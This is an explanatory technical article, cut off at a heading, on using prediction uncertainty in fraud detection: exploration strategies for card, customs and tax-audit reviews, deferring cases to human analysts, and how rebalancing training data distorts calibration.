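
These figures are only as reliable as the draws used to compute them. If the spread of the draws comes from a fixed dropout rate or a sampler's noise setting, it may be a poor guide to how far a new label would move the score.

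### Looking more than one review ahead

A bank can use spread to find more fraud even if it isn't trying to improve its classifier. Suppose investigators have time for two reviews and can choose from payment A, payment B and a second payment identical to B. If they start with A, they find an average of 0.60 frauds, whichever payment they review next. If they start with B, they can use the result to choose the second payment. If B is fraudulent, they review the identical payment, which now has a 67% chance of being fraudulent. Otherwise they review A, which has a 30% chance. They then find an average of 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.67 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.71 frauds.

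In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) analyse this problem in general and list fraud detection among its applications. When only one review remains, it is always best to review the case with the highest predictive mean. With more reviews left, a less likely case can be the better choice if its label gives information about others. Their smallest example has two reviews and three cases. Two of the cases are linked, so that both are targets with probability ε and otherwise neither is, and the third is separately a target with a higher probability δ. Starting with the most likely case finds ε + δ targets on average, and starting with a linked case finds ε(1 − δ) more. For ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.30, the averages are 0.55 and 0.725.

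Garnett and colleagues prove that the advantage of looking further ahead has no upper limit, although their proof relies on specially constructed groups of linked cases. In fraud detection, linked cases could be payments from one fraud ring that uses a batch of stolen cards at a single shop.

Planning several reviews ahead is difficult because the program has to consider every possible choice, both possible results, every choice that could follow, and so on. For n payments and ℓ reviews, the computation grows as (2n)^ℓ, which is 8 billion combinations for 1,000 payments and three reviews. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) tries to avoid this computation by training a network to imitate a far-sighted policy.

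Planning ahead also requires results to come back between reviews. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) shows that if a team picks all its cases at once and no later round follows, choosing the cases with the highest probabilities is again optimal. A bank that draws up one list each morning could benefit from learning between days, but not within a day.

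### Three ways to order the queue

A bank can rank payments by their mean score, by the mean minus an adjustment for spread, or by the mean plus that adjustment. The adjustment here is half the standard deviation, chosen only for illustration. The table compares these rankings for payments A and B and the two earlier payments, C and D, assuming equal amounts. Payment C had a score of 0.10 from all 30 networks, while payment D had 0.01 from 28 of them and 0.90 from two.

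| | Mean | Uncertain cases moved down | Uncertain cases moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Payment B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Payment C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Payment D | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.18 |

Ranking by the mean finds the most fraud today, provided the mean is calibrated.

Moving uncertain cases down the list gives a steadier success rate. Ten payments like A contain three frauds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ten payments identical to B also contain three on average, but the standard deviation is 3.5, because whichever draw is right applies to all ten. A manager who has to show that investigators' time is well spent might prefer the steadier result. However, when the adjustment changes which payments make the list, investigators find fewer frauds on average and produce fewer informative labels. If a bank's highest scores are often exaggerated,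 recalibrating them addresses the problem more directly than moving uncertain cases down.

Moving uncertain cases up the review list helps the bank learn. It puts payment D above payment C, although D is less likely to be fraudulent. Finding fraud at D would raise the probability of fraud for an identical payment from 7% to 78%, whereas no result at C would change anything. How much to add to an uncertain payment's priority should depend on how many similar payments the bank expects and how many of them it will have to decide without a review.

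In active learning, a program chooses which cases people should label. Uncertainty sampling, one of the simplest methods, selects those with a predictive mean closest to 0.5. Despite its name, it differs from the last policy. Like predictive entropy, it ignores the spread, so it would treat A and B as equally informative and rank D last.

### Card payments: five exploratory reviews a day

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested such rules on 12 million Worldline card payments over 60 days. Roughly 0.2% of the 200,000 or so daily payments were fraudulent, or about 400 a day. Investigators could check 100 payments a day, so even a perfect ranking would have caught only a quarter of the frauds.

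The baseline strategy was to review the 100 payments with the highest scores, add their labels to the training data and retrain a random forest for the next day. The exploratory strategies used 95 reviews for the highest-scoring payments and the other five for learning. Another group added 1,000 payments to the training data each day and labelled them genuine without checking. Carcillo and colleagues repeated each run 20 times and measured precision among the top 100.

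| Reviewed each day | Added without review | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 95 highest scores, 5 random payments | – | Significantly worse |
| 95 highest scores, 5 statistically unusual payments | – | Significantly worse |
| 95 highest scores, 5 payments with scores near 0.5 | – | No improvement |
| 100 highest scores | 1,000 random payments | Precision 5.84% higher |
| 95 highest scores, 5 payments with scores near 0.5 | 1,000 random payments | Precision 5.15% higher |

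Uncertainty sampling did not beat reviewing the highest scores, probably because a score of 0.5 did not indicate real doubt. The classifier learned from balanced data, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to roughly the average fraud rate. In Carcillo and colleagues' figures for 2.4 million cards, only 0.35% of the cards with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 0.13% of all cards, 23% of those above 0.95 and 62% of those above 0.99. At a rate of 0.35%, reviewing five cards a day for 60 days would find about one fraud.

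The cards that were about equally likely to be fraudulent or genuine had scores close to 1. Carcillo and colleagues note that a threshold above 0.5 may suit fraud detection better, but they kept 0.5 in the experiment. With a corrected threshold, uncertainty sampling would pick payments near the top of the ranking, many of which investigators already review.

The successful strategy adds random payments to the training data and assumes they are genuine, so investigators don't have to review them. Investigators only see suspicious payments, so a classifier trained on their labels alone gets a distorted picture of genuine behaviour, which the random payments help correct. Because fraud is so rare, only about two of the 1,000 labels assumed each day are wrong. The method worked best with about 2% of the day's payments, or 4,000. Beyond that, precision began to fall because genuine payments increasingly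 outnumbered fraudulent ones in the training data.

Copying genuine payments that investigators had already labelled, or synthesising new ones from them, did not work as well, so the benefit came from new information about ordinary payments and not just from more genuine examples. Removing some of the genuine payments investigators had checked also made the results worse.

Investigators contact cardholders, so Carcillo and colleagues ran a second test that ranked cards instead of payments. Precision rose by 3.21% when they gave each card the score of its riskiest payment and added random payments, labelled as genuine, to the training data. Exploratory reviews again brought no improvement.

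Carcillo and colleagues attribute the failure of exploration to the rarity of fraud and the small number of payments a team can review. The second explanation is consistent with *Fermat ProbCover* (2026), which notes that many uncertainty-based strategies may do no better than random selection when people can label only a few cases. In that situation, it recommends covering the range of different cases first and refining the decision boundary later.

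### Customs: one inspection in ten for learning

Customs officers face a similar problem, but fraud is more common and they can inspect more cases. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) used import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. These countries had inspected nearly every import, so the researchers could simulate what officers would have found under different inspection strategies.

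The simulation began with one month of training data and full inspection. The inspection rate then fell by 10 percentage points a week until officers were checking 10% of imports. Every week, a neural network ranked the new imports and was trained on the latest inspection results. One strategy used the ranking to choose all inspections. The hybrid strategies used it to choose 90% of inspections and reserved the other 10%, or 1% of all imports, for exploration.

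The table shows how much extra duty each strategy collected, as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have collected, averaged over the last 13 weeks.

| | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of imports that were fraudulent | 1.6% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| Revenue share with no exploration | 0.596 | 0.832 | 0.156 |
| Revenue share with 10% random inspections | 0.615 | 0.840 | 0.567 |
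| Revenue share with 10% uncertain and varied cases | 0.618 | 0.845 | 0.577 |

Exploration made little difference in countries M and N, where the ranking worked well without it. In country T, the ranking sometimes failed because trade patterns had changed. For one group of products, two countries supplied most of the imports in 2015, but a third was dominant by 2019. Without exploration, the network kept selecting importers already in its data. In five years it selected 410,949 items from only 1,392 importers. The exploratory inspections covered 8,744 importers with a tenth as many items.

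Exploratory inspections earn less in the short run. In country T, most of them brought in $180 each on average, and about 6% found fraud. Items that only the hybrid's own ranking selected brought in $1,882 each on average, and 36% were fraudulent. Exploration had improved the ranking enough to pay for itself many times over. The published counts imply that the hybrid found about 114,500 frauds in five years, compared with 48,400 without exploration. Kim and colleagues report that it also brought in about three times the revenue.

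One importer, for example, declared 59 items between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated officers inspected none. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud worth $71 in extra tax. With that label, the network detected the importer's later frauds, including one worth $2,387. The hybrid inspected another 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud, and the strategy without exploration inspected 74 of them.

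Exploration takes time to improve results. On a synthetic dataset covering a single year, all the hybrid strategies did slightly worse than the ranking alone, with revenue shares of 0.287 to 0.292 against 0.303. The best amount of exploration also varied widely, from 1% of inspections in country M to 30% in country T, and a customs office could not know in advance which of these its own country resembled.

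Choosing cases carefully worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. In country T, random inspections achieved 0.567 and the best alternative 0.577, so nearly all the benefit came from looking beyond the familiar importers. For this reason, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with random exploration. Their own method also weighted cases by uncertainty, which it calculated with a formula that peaks at a score of 0.5, without using draws of the model's weights.

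The amount of exploration may explain much of the difference between the customs and card results. In country T, about 41,000 exploratory inspections found around 2,400 frauds over five years. Worldline's investigators would have made 300 exploratory reviews in 60 days. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 300 random reviews would probably have found one fraud or none, which is too few to change a classifier much. Neither experiment includes fraudsters' reactions. The importers in Kim and colleagues' data expected officers to inspect almost everything, and might have cheated more, or differently, if they had known the inspection rate was 10%.

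### Tax audits: when a bonus for uncertainty goes wrong

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) directly tested moving uncertain cases up the review list. It simulated audit selection using tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the US tax agency, the IRS, had already chosen at random and examined closely. Each year, a program picked 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted how much extra tax each audit would bring in. The uncertainty bonus added a multiple of the variance between the trees' predictions to that estimate.

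Ranking by predicted value recovered $43.6 million over the whole period, and adding the bonus for uncertainty recovered $42.4 million. The confidence intervals overlap, so the bonus may not have reduced the amount recovered, but it did not visibly increase it. Selecting every audit at random recovered $12.7 million. Audits found little or nothing 36.5% of the time without the bonus, 38.6% with it and 53.1% with random selection.

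The bonus shifted audits toward people with high incomes. Prediction errors were larger for those returns, and Henderson and colleagues suggest several reasons, including sparse data and audits that give an incomplete picture of wealthy people's taxes. The variance between trees mixed aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so the program kept selecting cases that were hard to predict, whether or not more audits would improve the predictions.

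A bank that adds a bonus to expected losses in euros could have the same problem. The spread of a × p grows with the amount, so the bonus would favour large payments even if their labels improved the classifier no more than those of small ones. The bank could avoid this by calculating the value of a label separately, from the variance of the fraud probabilities and the number of similar payments to come.

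Ranking by predicted value did well without deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues suggest that model errors and yearly changes in the tax returns provided enough variety, but warn that this may not hold in a larger population. The ranking method was much worse at estimating the average amount of tax people underpay, with an error of 16.4%. Making a small share of the audits random reduced the error to 6.1% but also lowered revenue to $41.3 million. A bank could likewise use random reviews to check the fraud rate and calibration outside the alerts, where many payments never get a reliable label.

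The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the IRS has since begun piloting AI to choose returns for its research audits. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), identifies the results of past examinations as another source of information for the IRS's selection models.

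### Random choice in proportion to risk

Always reviewing the most suspicious cases can leave a model wrong no matter how many labels it collects. Revelas and colleagues show this with simulated insurance claims. Each claim has two features between 0 and 1, and each feature has a true weight of 1. The insurer starts by believing that the weights are about 2 and 1. The insurer investigates one claim at a time and picks the type it considers most likely to be fraudulent, which is always the one where both features equal 1.

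After 1,000 investigations, the insurer knows the fraud rate for that type of claim very well. But the rate depends only on the sum of the two weights, so more investigations of the same kind would not show how that sum is divided between them. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as the true weights of 1 and 1, and the starting beliefs pull the estimate towards the wrong pair. The insurer would then estimate a fraud probability of about 82% for a claim with only the first feature and about 62% for a claim with only the second, when the true figure for both is 73%.

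Revelas and colleagues suggest choosing claims at random, each with a chance proportional to its predicted fraud probability. Investigators still review suspicious claims most often, but they also review others. In 50 simulated runs, this strategy converged on the correct weights, but the researchers have not proved that it always will.

They also tested Thompson sampling, a standard method that uses the posterior directly. The program divides claims into groups, draws one plausible fraud rate for each group from its posterior, and investigates a claim from the group with the highest draw. A group with a wide posterior sometimes gets a high draw, so the method also explores groups whose fraud rates are uncertain. With 50 groups, Thompson sampling quickly learned the high fraud rates but had trouble learning the low ones, because it seldom chose those groups. Part of the difference between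 the two strategies arises because Thompson sampling learned each group's rate separately, while the other strategy used a formula that connected all the claims. The comparison measured how accurately each strategy learned the fraud probabilities, not how many frauds it found.

Choosing card payments for review strictly in proportion to their risk would greatly reduce precision. Suppose investigators can review 100 of a day's 200,000 payments, and that 100 payments have a 60% chance of being fraudulent while the rest have a 0.1% chance. The lower-risk payments would take up about four fifths of the reviews because there are so many of them, and precision would fall to about 13%, from 60% if investigators reviewed only the 100 riskiest. Reserving a fixed number of reviews for exploration, as in the card and customs experiments, limits the loss. With five random reviews a day, precision would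 fall only to 57%.

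## Dividing decisions between a model and fraud analysts

The examples so far assumed that a review is always correct. Real fraud analysts make mistakes, and they may miss half of the frauds among payments that are hard for a model to classify. Sending those payments to an analyst can then cost more than letting the model decide.

Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, have tried to predict which mistakes each analyst will make and to assign cases accordingly. In their first experiment, which used simulated analysts, this often did worse than picking analysts at random. A later version, also tested with simulated analysts, cut the cost of errors by about 8% compared with the closest competing method.

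### The reject option

With the reject option, a model decides the cases it is confident about and defers the rest to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. A bank can measure confidence by the score's distance from a threshold or by the spread of the predictive distribution.

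Suppose that both kinds of error cost the same and that an analyst is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the case. A calibrated model that gives a payment a fraud probability p and picks the likelier outcome is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Deferral then reduces errors when

min(p, 1 − p) > 0.10

The model should decide payments it scores below 0.10 or above 0.90 and defer the rest to the analyst. If the analyst has time for only some of them, those scored closest to 0.5 should come first. The model's score is enough for the best choice here because the analyst is equally reliable on every payment.

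When an analyst's reliability varies between payments, the reject option can defer the wrong ones. Suppose the analyst has time to review one of two payments, E and F. The model has a 40% chance of being wrong about E and a 25% chance of being wrong about F, while the analyst's chances are 45% and 5%. The reject option defers E because the model is more likely to be wrong about it, which gives 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 errors on average. Deferring F would give 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45.

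### When deferral raises the cost

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) measured the error rates of three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed payments that a large online retailer's model had scored too high to approve automatically and too low to reject automatically. About 15% of these payments were fraudulent. When the analysts could see the model's score, they caught 49.3% of the frauds and wrongly rejected 12% of the genuine payments.

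If those rates hold for every payment, and the costs are the earlier €76 for a missed fraud, €20 for blocking a genuine customer and €5 for a review, the average cost of deferring a payment is

5 + 0.507 × 76p + 0.12 × 20(1 − p)

| Probability of fraud | Cheapest automatic decision | Cost of that decision | Cost of a review without errors | Cost of a review with the measured error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
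| 0.10 | Approve | €7.60 | €5.00 | €11.01 |
| 0.21 | Block | €15.80 | €5.00 | €14.99 |
| 0.30 | Block | €14.00 | €5.00 | €18.24 |
| 0.50 | Block | €10.00 | €5.00 | €25.47 |

At a fraud probability of 0.50, the prediction is as uncertain as it can be, yet deferring to an analyst costs €15.47 more than blocking. Deferral would cost more even if the review were free, because the analyst misses about half of the frauds. Review was the cheapest choice for probabilities between 0.07 and 0.75 with perfect analysts, but these error rates shrink that range to about 0.19 to 0.22. The exact limits depend on the assumed costs and on the assumption that analysts miss frauds equally often at every score, which the experiment did not establish.

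The second decision maker can also be a program. *FAA Framework* (2025) passes a classifier's borderline alerts to a language model that investigates them. Investigating 1,500 alerts, about 0.3% of the test payments, raised the F1 score by 8.7–8.8% on two datasets. Here too, the investigator has to be more reliable than the classifier on those cases.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) points out that a model may rank payments well while the bank has too few audited cases to justify automatic approval. Under the paper's procedure, a score is a reason to consider automation, but the bank can automate only if recent audits support it and the team can handle the remaining reviews.

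### A million applications and 50 simulated analysts

To predict analysts' mistakes, researchers need to know who decided each case and whether it was actually fraud. No large public fraud dataset contained this information, so the Feedzai researchers built one in two stages.

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six sets of one million synthetic applications for online bank accounts, with 30 features each, covering eight months. The researchers added noise to a bank's real applications, trained GANs on the result and sampled from one of them. About 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent, with monthly rates between 0.85% and 1.5%. The fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity and quickly use up the account's credit. The real data included only applicants who had passed a basic legal and eligibility check, because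 a bank never learns whether the people it turned away were fraudsters.

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, added the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. For each application, their program takes the true label and flips it with a probability that depends on the case:

chance of rejecting a genuine application = σ(β₀ − αs)

chance of accepting a fraudulent application = σ(β₁ + αs)

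Here s combines the application's features and the model's score, using different weights for each analyst. The two β values set the analyst's overall error rates, and α sets how much those rates vary between cases. For example, with β₀ = −2 and α = 4, an analyst wrongly rejects 12% of genuine applications when s is 0, 50% when s is −0.5, and 2% when s is +0.5. Some simulated analysts follow the model's score closely, some rely on few features, and some are especially likely to reject older applicants.

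### Predicting errors and assigning cases

Learning to defer adds a prediction of the analyst's errors to the model's own uncertainty. For a team with limited time, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to estimate each case's probability of fraud.
2. Train another model on past reviews to predict, from the case's features and the analyst's identity, whether that analyst will make a mistake.
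3. For each new case, compute the expected cost of approving it automatically, rejecting it automatically or giving it to each available analyst.
4. Choose one option per case so that the total cost is as low as possible and no analyst exceeds their workload.

For an analyst, the expected cost in step 3 is

cost of a false alarm × P(false alarm) + cost of a missed fraud × P(missed fraud)

Step 4 has to consider all the cases together. Suppose two analysts can each take one case. Analyst 1's mistakes would cost €2 on average on the first case and €3 on the second, while Analyst 2's would cost €4 and €12. A program that goes through the cases in order gives the first to Analyst 1 and has to give the second to Analyst 2, for an average total of €14. Swapping the two assignments reduces that total to €7.

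The Feedzai methods need only one analyst's opinion per training case, which is what a bank normally has, whereas many earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every case.

### When random assignment won

Alves and colleagues compared this approach with the reject option on the FiFAR data. The reject option automatically rejected the top-scoring 5% of applications in each batch, gave the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. Two other versions used predicted errors to choose the analysts, either case by case or for the whole batch at once.

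The table gives the total cost of errors, with one missed fraud as the unit. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average across different workload settings, and the standard deviation between repetitions was at most 17. For the model alone, the total was 918.

| Simulated team | Random analyst | Lowest predicted cost, case by case | Lowest predicted cost for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
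| Mixed | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Follow the model's score | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Rely on few features | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

For mixed teams, random assignment had the lowest cost in all 16 settings. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds for a model to learn when each analyst would miss one. Predicting errors for the whole batch helped only for teams whose mistakes followed simpler patterns.

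### The 2024 experiment

The 2024 paper used nine simulated analysts and let the program choose which alerts to leave to a classifier. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, and all other applications went through automatically. At the lower of two alert rates, the alert model flagged 52% of frauds, so the other 48% never reached an analyst, however well the program assigned the alerts.

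Alves and colleagues had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. They trained one error model for the whole team and compared it with four baselines: rejecting every alert, leaving every alert to the classifier, assigning alerts at random among the analysts and the classifier, and training a separate error model for each analyst. The last baseline assigned alerts one by one and moved to the next-best analyst when an analyst's quota was full.

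They tested three cost ratios, in which a false alarm cost 1.1%, 5.7% or 28.5% as much as a missed fraud. The highest is close to the 26% implied by the €20 and €76 used above. The table shows the cost per 100 alerts, as a multiple of the cost of one missed fraud, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Genuine applications flagged | Relative cost of a false alarm | Reject all | Classifier alone | Random | Separate error models | Team error model |
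|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| 5% | 5.7% | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 3.63 ± 0.07 | 3.40 ± 0.04 |
| 5% | 28.5% | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 ± 0.2 | 11.13 ± 0.04 | 10.2 ± 0.2 |
| 15% | 1.1% | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| 15% | 5.7% | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 ± 0.1 | 3.55 ± 0.03 | 3.19 ± 0.03 |
| 15% | 28.5% | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 ± 0.1 | 5.23 ± 0.08 | 4.85 ± 0.09 |

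The paper reports an average saving of 8.4%, which roughly matches the gap between the last two columns. The saving over random assignment ranged from 1% to 19%. The first row is inconclusive because the team error model beat separate models in only 13 of 25 runs and random assignment in 14. In the other five scenarios, it beat each alternative in at least 19 of 25 runs.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because the 25 runs for each scenario all used the same nine simulated analysts. The runs varied the workloads and the past cases each analyst had seen, but another team might have given a different result, as happened in the FiFAR experiment.

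The baselines did not include the reject option, which had performed best with mixed teams in the FiFAR experiment. Random assignment is easier to beat because it ignores the model's confidence. The experiment also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, and assigned no cost to analysts' time. A bank would want to know whether the classifier could handle many more of the easy alerts and reduce the number that analysts review.

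The published formula may also miss some savings. Alves and colleagues give costly mistakes more weight in training, then choose the assignment with the highest sum of weighted probabilities of a correct decision. (The printed formula minimises this sum, but the text makes clear that they meant to maximise it.) For a single alert, this picks the cheapest option. Across many alerts, it gives the same increase in weighted probability equal value on every alert, although more money is at stake on some than on others. When a false alarm costs 5.7% as much as a missed fraud, the amount at stake, as a fraction of the cost of a missed fraud, is p + 0.057(1 − p), where p is the probability of fraud. This is 0.08 when p is 2% and 0.53 when p is 50%. Multiplying each weighted probability by this amount would make maximising the sum equivalent to minimising the total expected cost.

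### What simulated analysts cannot show

The advantage of using people in the 2024 simulation came partly from its design. Alves and colleagues set each analyst's average cost close to the classifier's, but capped it at 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. When false alarms had the lowest cost, the classifier alone did no better than rejecting every alert, so the cap ensured that every analyst had a lower average cost than the classifier.

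The simulated mistakes also follow a fixed formula based on recorded features. A real analyst might phone the customer, recognise a scam from the previous week or become careless at the end of a shift. The results therefore can't show whether 2,900 real decisions would be enough to predict an analyst's errors, or whether those errors have a stable pattern.

How cases are assigned can also change the analysts' performance. Alves and colleagues warn that a system might give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured results would then get worse. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to allow fair comparisons and provide new training data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts who change over time.

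Even basic error rates for analysts are hard to find. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts stop 85% of flagged account takeovers but only 55% of flagged scams in which the customer authorised the payment. According to its documentation, every result about analyst capacity depends on these assumptions. A gap that large would matter for deferral, because two payments with the same score could be worth very different amounts of an analyst's time.

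To use learning to defer, a bank must record who reviewed each alert and what they decided. Gilfix and Gicqueau write in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that such records may shape legal disputes over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment.

### How real analysts respond to a score

Two experiments tested whether seeing the model's score helps real analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, and Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) worked with the same retailer and the same three analysts. Half of the payments in the first experiment's sample were fraudulent, while the second kept the natural rate of 15%.

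| | 2021, no score | 2021, with score | 2022, no score | 2022, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct decisions | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Frauds caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Genuine payments rejected | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Average time per payment | 59.5 s | 44.6 s | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate may have contributed to the poor results in 2021, since analysts used to seeing less fraud would approve too many cases. The analysts worked without the score first in both experiments, so practice could explain some of the change. With only three analysts, the results may not apply to other teams.

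Much of the time saved in 2022 probably came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten extra minutes for each referral, and the share of payments referred fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. If the averages include those minutes, the drop in referrals accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time. The retailer cared more about lost revenue, which fell from 9.5% to 8.9% of the possible total, a change small enough to be due to chance. The analysts were still useful by this measure, since approving everything would have lost about 13%, given the study's cost estimates and assuming fraudulent and genuine payments had the same average value. The study didn't test the model deciding these payments alone, so we can't tell whether deferring them to analysts was worthwhile.

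Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed analysts the six features that had most influenced each score. This slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, yet the share of decisions they felt sure about rose from 24% to between 27% and 36%. Evaluating a display therefore requires measuring analysts' errors, not just asking them whether it helps.

### Would showing the spread help?

Neither experiment showed analysts how much a model's predictions varied across draws of its weights. More recently, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025) compared 52 employees of a Georgian bank working with or without language models, but did not test uncertainty estimates.

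Evidence from other fields on showing people a model's uncertainty is mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites one study in which showing high uncertainty reduced users' trust and another in which showing the model's confidence as a percentage had little effect. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. If fraud analysts behave the same way, a narrow predictive distribution could discourage them from checking a payment that the model has scored wrongly.

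For some payments, though, analysts could use the spread to see where their own knowledge would matter. An analyst who recognises the kind of purchase in payment B might know whether its low or its high draws are right, whereas recognising the purchase in payment A would make little difference. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same set of payments, with fraud at its natural rate, showing one group only the mean and the other the mean and the spread, and comparing the cost of their mistakes.

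## Car insurance claims: how rebalancing the data changes scores and uncertainty

Showing analysts the spread of a prediction helps only if the spread reflects doubt about the case they are reviewing. Changes to the training data can also widen it. In *From prediction to trust*, Salem and colleagues trained networks on car insurance claims, with and without extra fraud cases. They report that the extra cases raised predictive uncertainty by 65% to 299%, especially on claims the networks got wrong, and they interpret this as better self-awareness.

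The published average scores suggest a simpler explanation. Before rebalancing, the average score matched the 6% fraud rate. Afterwards, it was two to four times that rate. Scores near 0 have little room to vary, so moving them towards 0.5 increases their spread, even if that spread predicts the networks' mistakes no better than before.

### Copied and synthetic frauds

Oversampling adds frauds instead of discarding genuine claims, as undersampling does. The simplest version, random oversampling, copies frauds picked at random. Salem and colleagues had 15,420 US claims, 923 of them fraudulent, and used 70% for training, or about 646 frauds and 10,148 genuine claims. If the classes are fully balanced, which is the usual choice, each fraud appears 15.7 times on average. A network that fits the balanced data well then overstates the odds of fraud by a factor of 15.7, just as it would after undersampling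 to the same balance. For example, it gives a claim with a 6% chance of fraud a score of 0.50.

Copies can also lead a classifier to memorise individual frauds. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, observed this in decision trees, which drew small, specific regions around the copied cases and grew much larger as the number of copies rose. Their alternative, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique (SMOTE), creates new cases between existing ones. For a fraud with features x, the program finds the five most similar frauds, picks one of them, x′, and computes

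new fraud = x + λ(x′ − x)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two policyholders are 30 and 40 years old, their cars are 2 and 7 years old, and λ is 0.4, the synthetic policyholder is 34 and has a four-year-old car.

Interpolation makes less sense for categories. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that SMOTE was designed for continuous variables and needs rounding or a special version for other kinds. Many of the insurance features are categories, such as make of car, marital status and policy type, so plain SMOTE can produce a policyholder who is 40% married and 60% single.

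Salem and colleagues avoided a common mistake by adding frauds only to the training claims. If an analyst oversamples before splitting the data, copies of test frauds, or synthetic cases made from them, end up in the training set. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found this mistake in 46 of the 110 applied papers it checked in full.

### Average scores before and after

Salem and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and a combination of the two. The dropout network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and scored each claim 300 times, and the ensemble had 50 networks. They trained each method on the original claims, claims with copied frauds and claims with frauds generated by SMOTE.

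They published the average score of fraudulent and genuine claims separately. Weighting these averages by the true shares of the two classes gives the average over all claims. For the combined method on the original data, that is

0.060 × 0.134 + 0.940 × 0.054 = 0.059

If the scores are calibrated, this average should be close to the fraud rate of 6.0%.

| Training data | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Combination |
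|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 6.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| With copied frauds | 21.2% | 12.4% | 24.9% |
| With SMOTE frauds | 17.0% | 12.9% | 21.5% |

All three methods' scores were right on average before rebalancing but not afterwards. In a test set of 4,626 claims with about 277 actual frauds, the combined method's scores would add up to 272 frauds with the original training data and 1,151 with copied frauds. The second total is about four times too high, which proves that those scores are miscalibrated. The scores from the original data may also be miscalibrated in parts of the range, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

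The rebalanced scores would be wrong even on balanced data. If half the claims were fraudulent, calibrated scores would average 0.50, but the published figures imply averages of 0.37 for the combined method with copied frauds and only 0.20 for the ensemble. The networks may have memorised the copies and so given new frauds lower scores. Dividing the odds by 15.7 would therefore probably overcorrect the ensemble's scores, turning a score of 0.12 into a probability of 0.9%. An insurer that wanted to keep these networks would have to fit a calibration curve to claims with the natural fraud rate.

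Salem and colleagues also point to the gap between the average scores of fraudulent and genuine claims, which they say grew from 0.08–0.10 to 0.28–0.34, though the ensemble's gap reached only 0.16–0.17. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking, because the scores within each class also spread out. Measured in standard deviations of those scores, the combined method's gap grew from 0.97 to 1.08 with copied frauds and 1.34 with SMOTE, while the ensemble's shrank from 0.86 to 0.85 and 0.77. These ratios are only a rough guide to the ranking, and AUC would be a better measure of it.

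### Where the 65% and 299% come from

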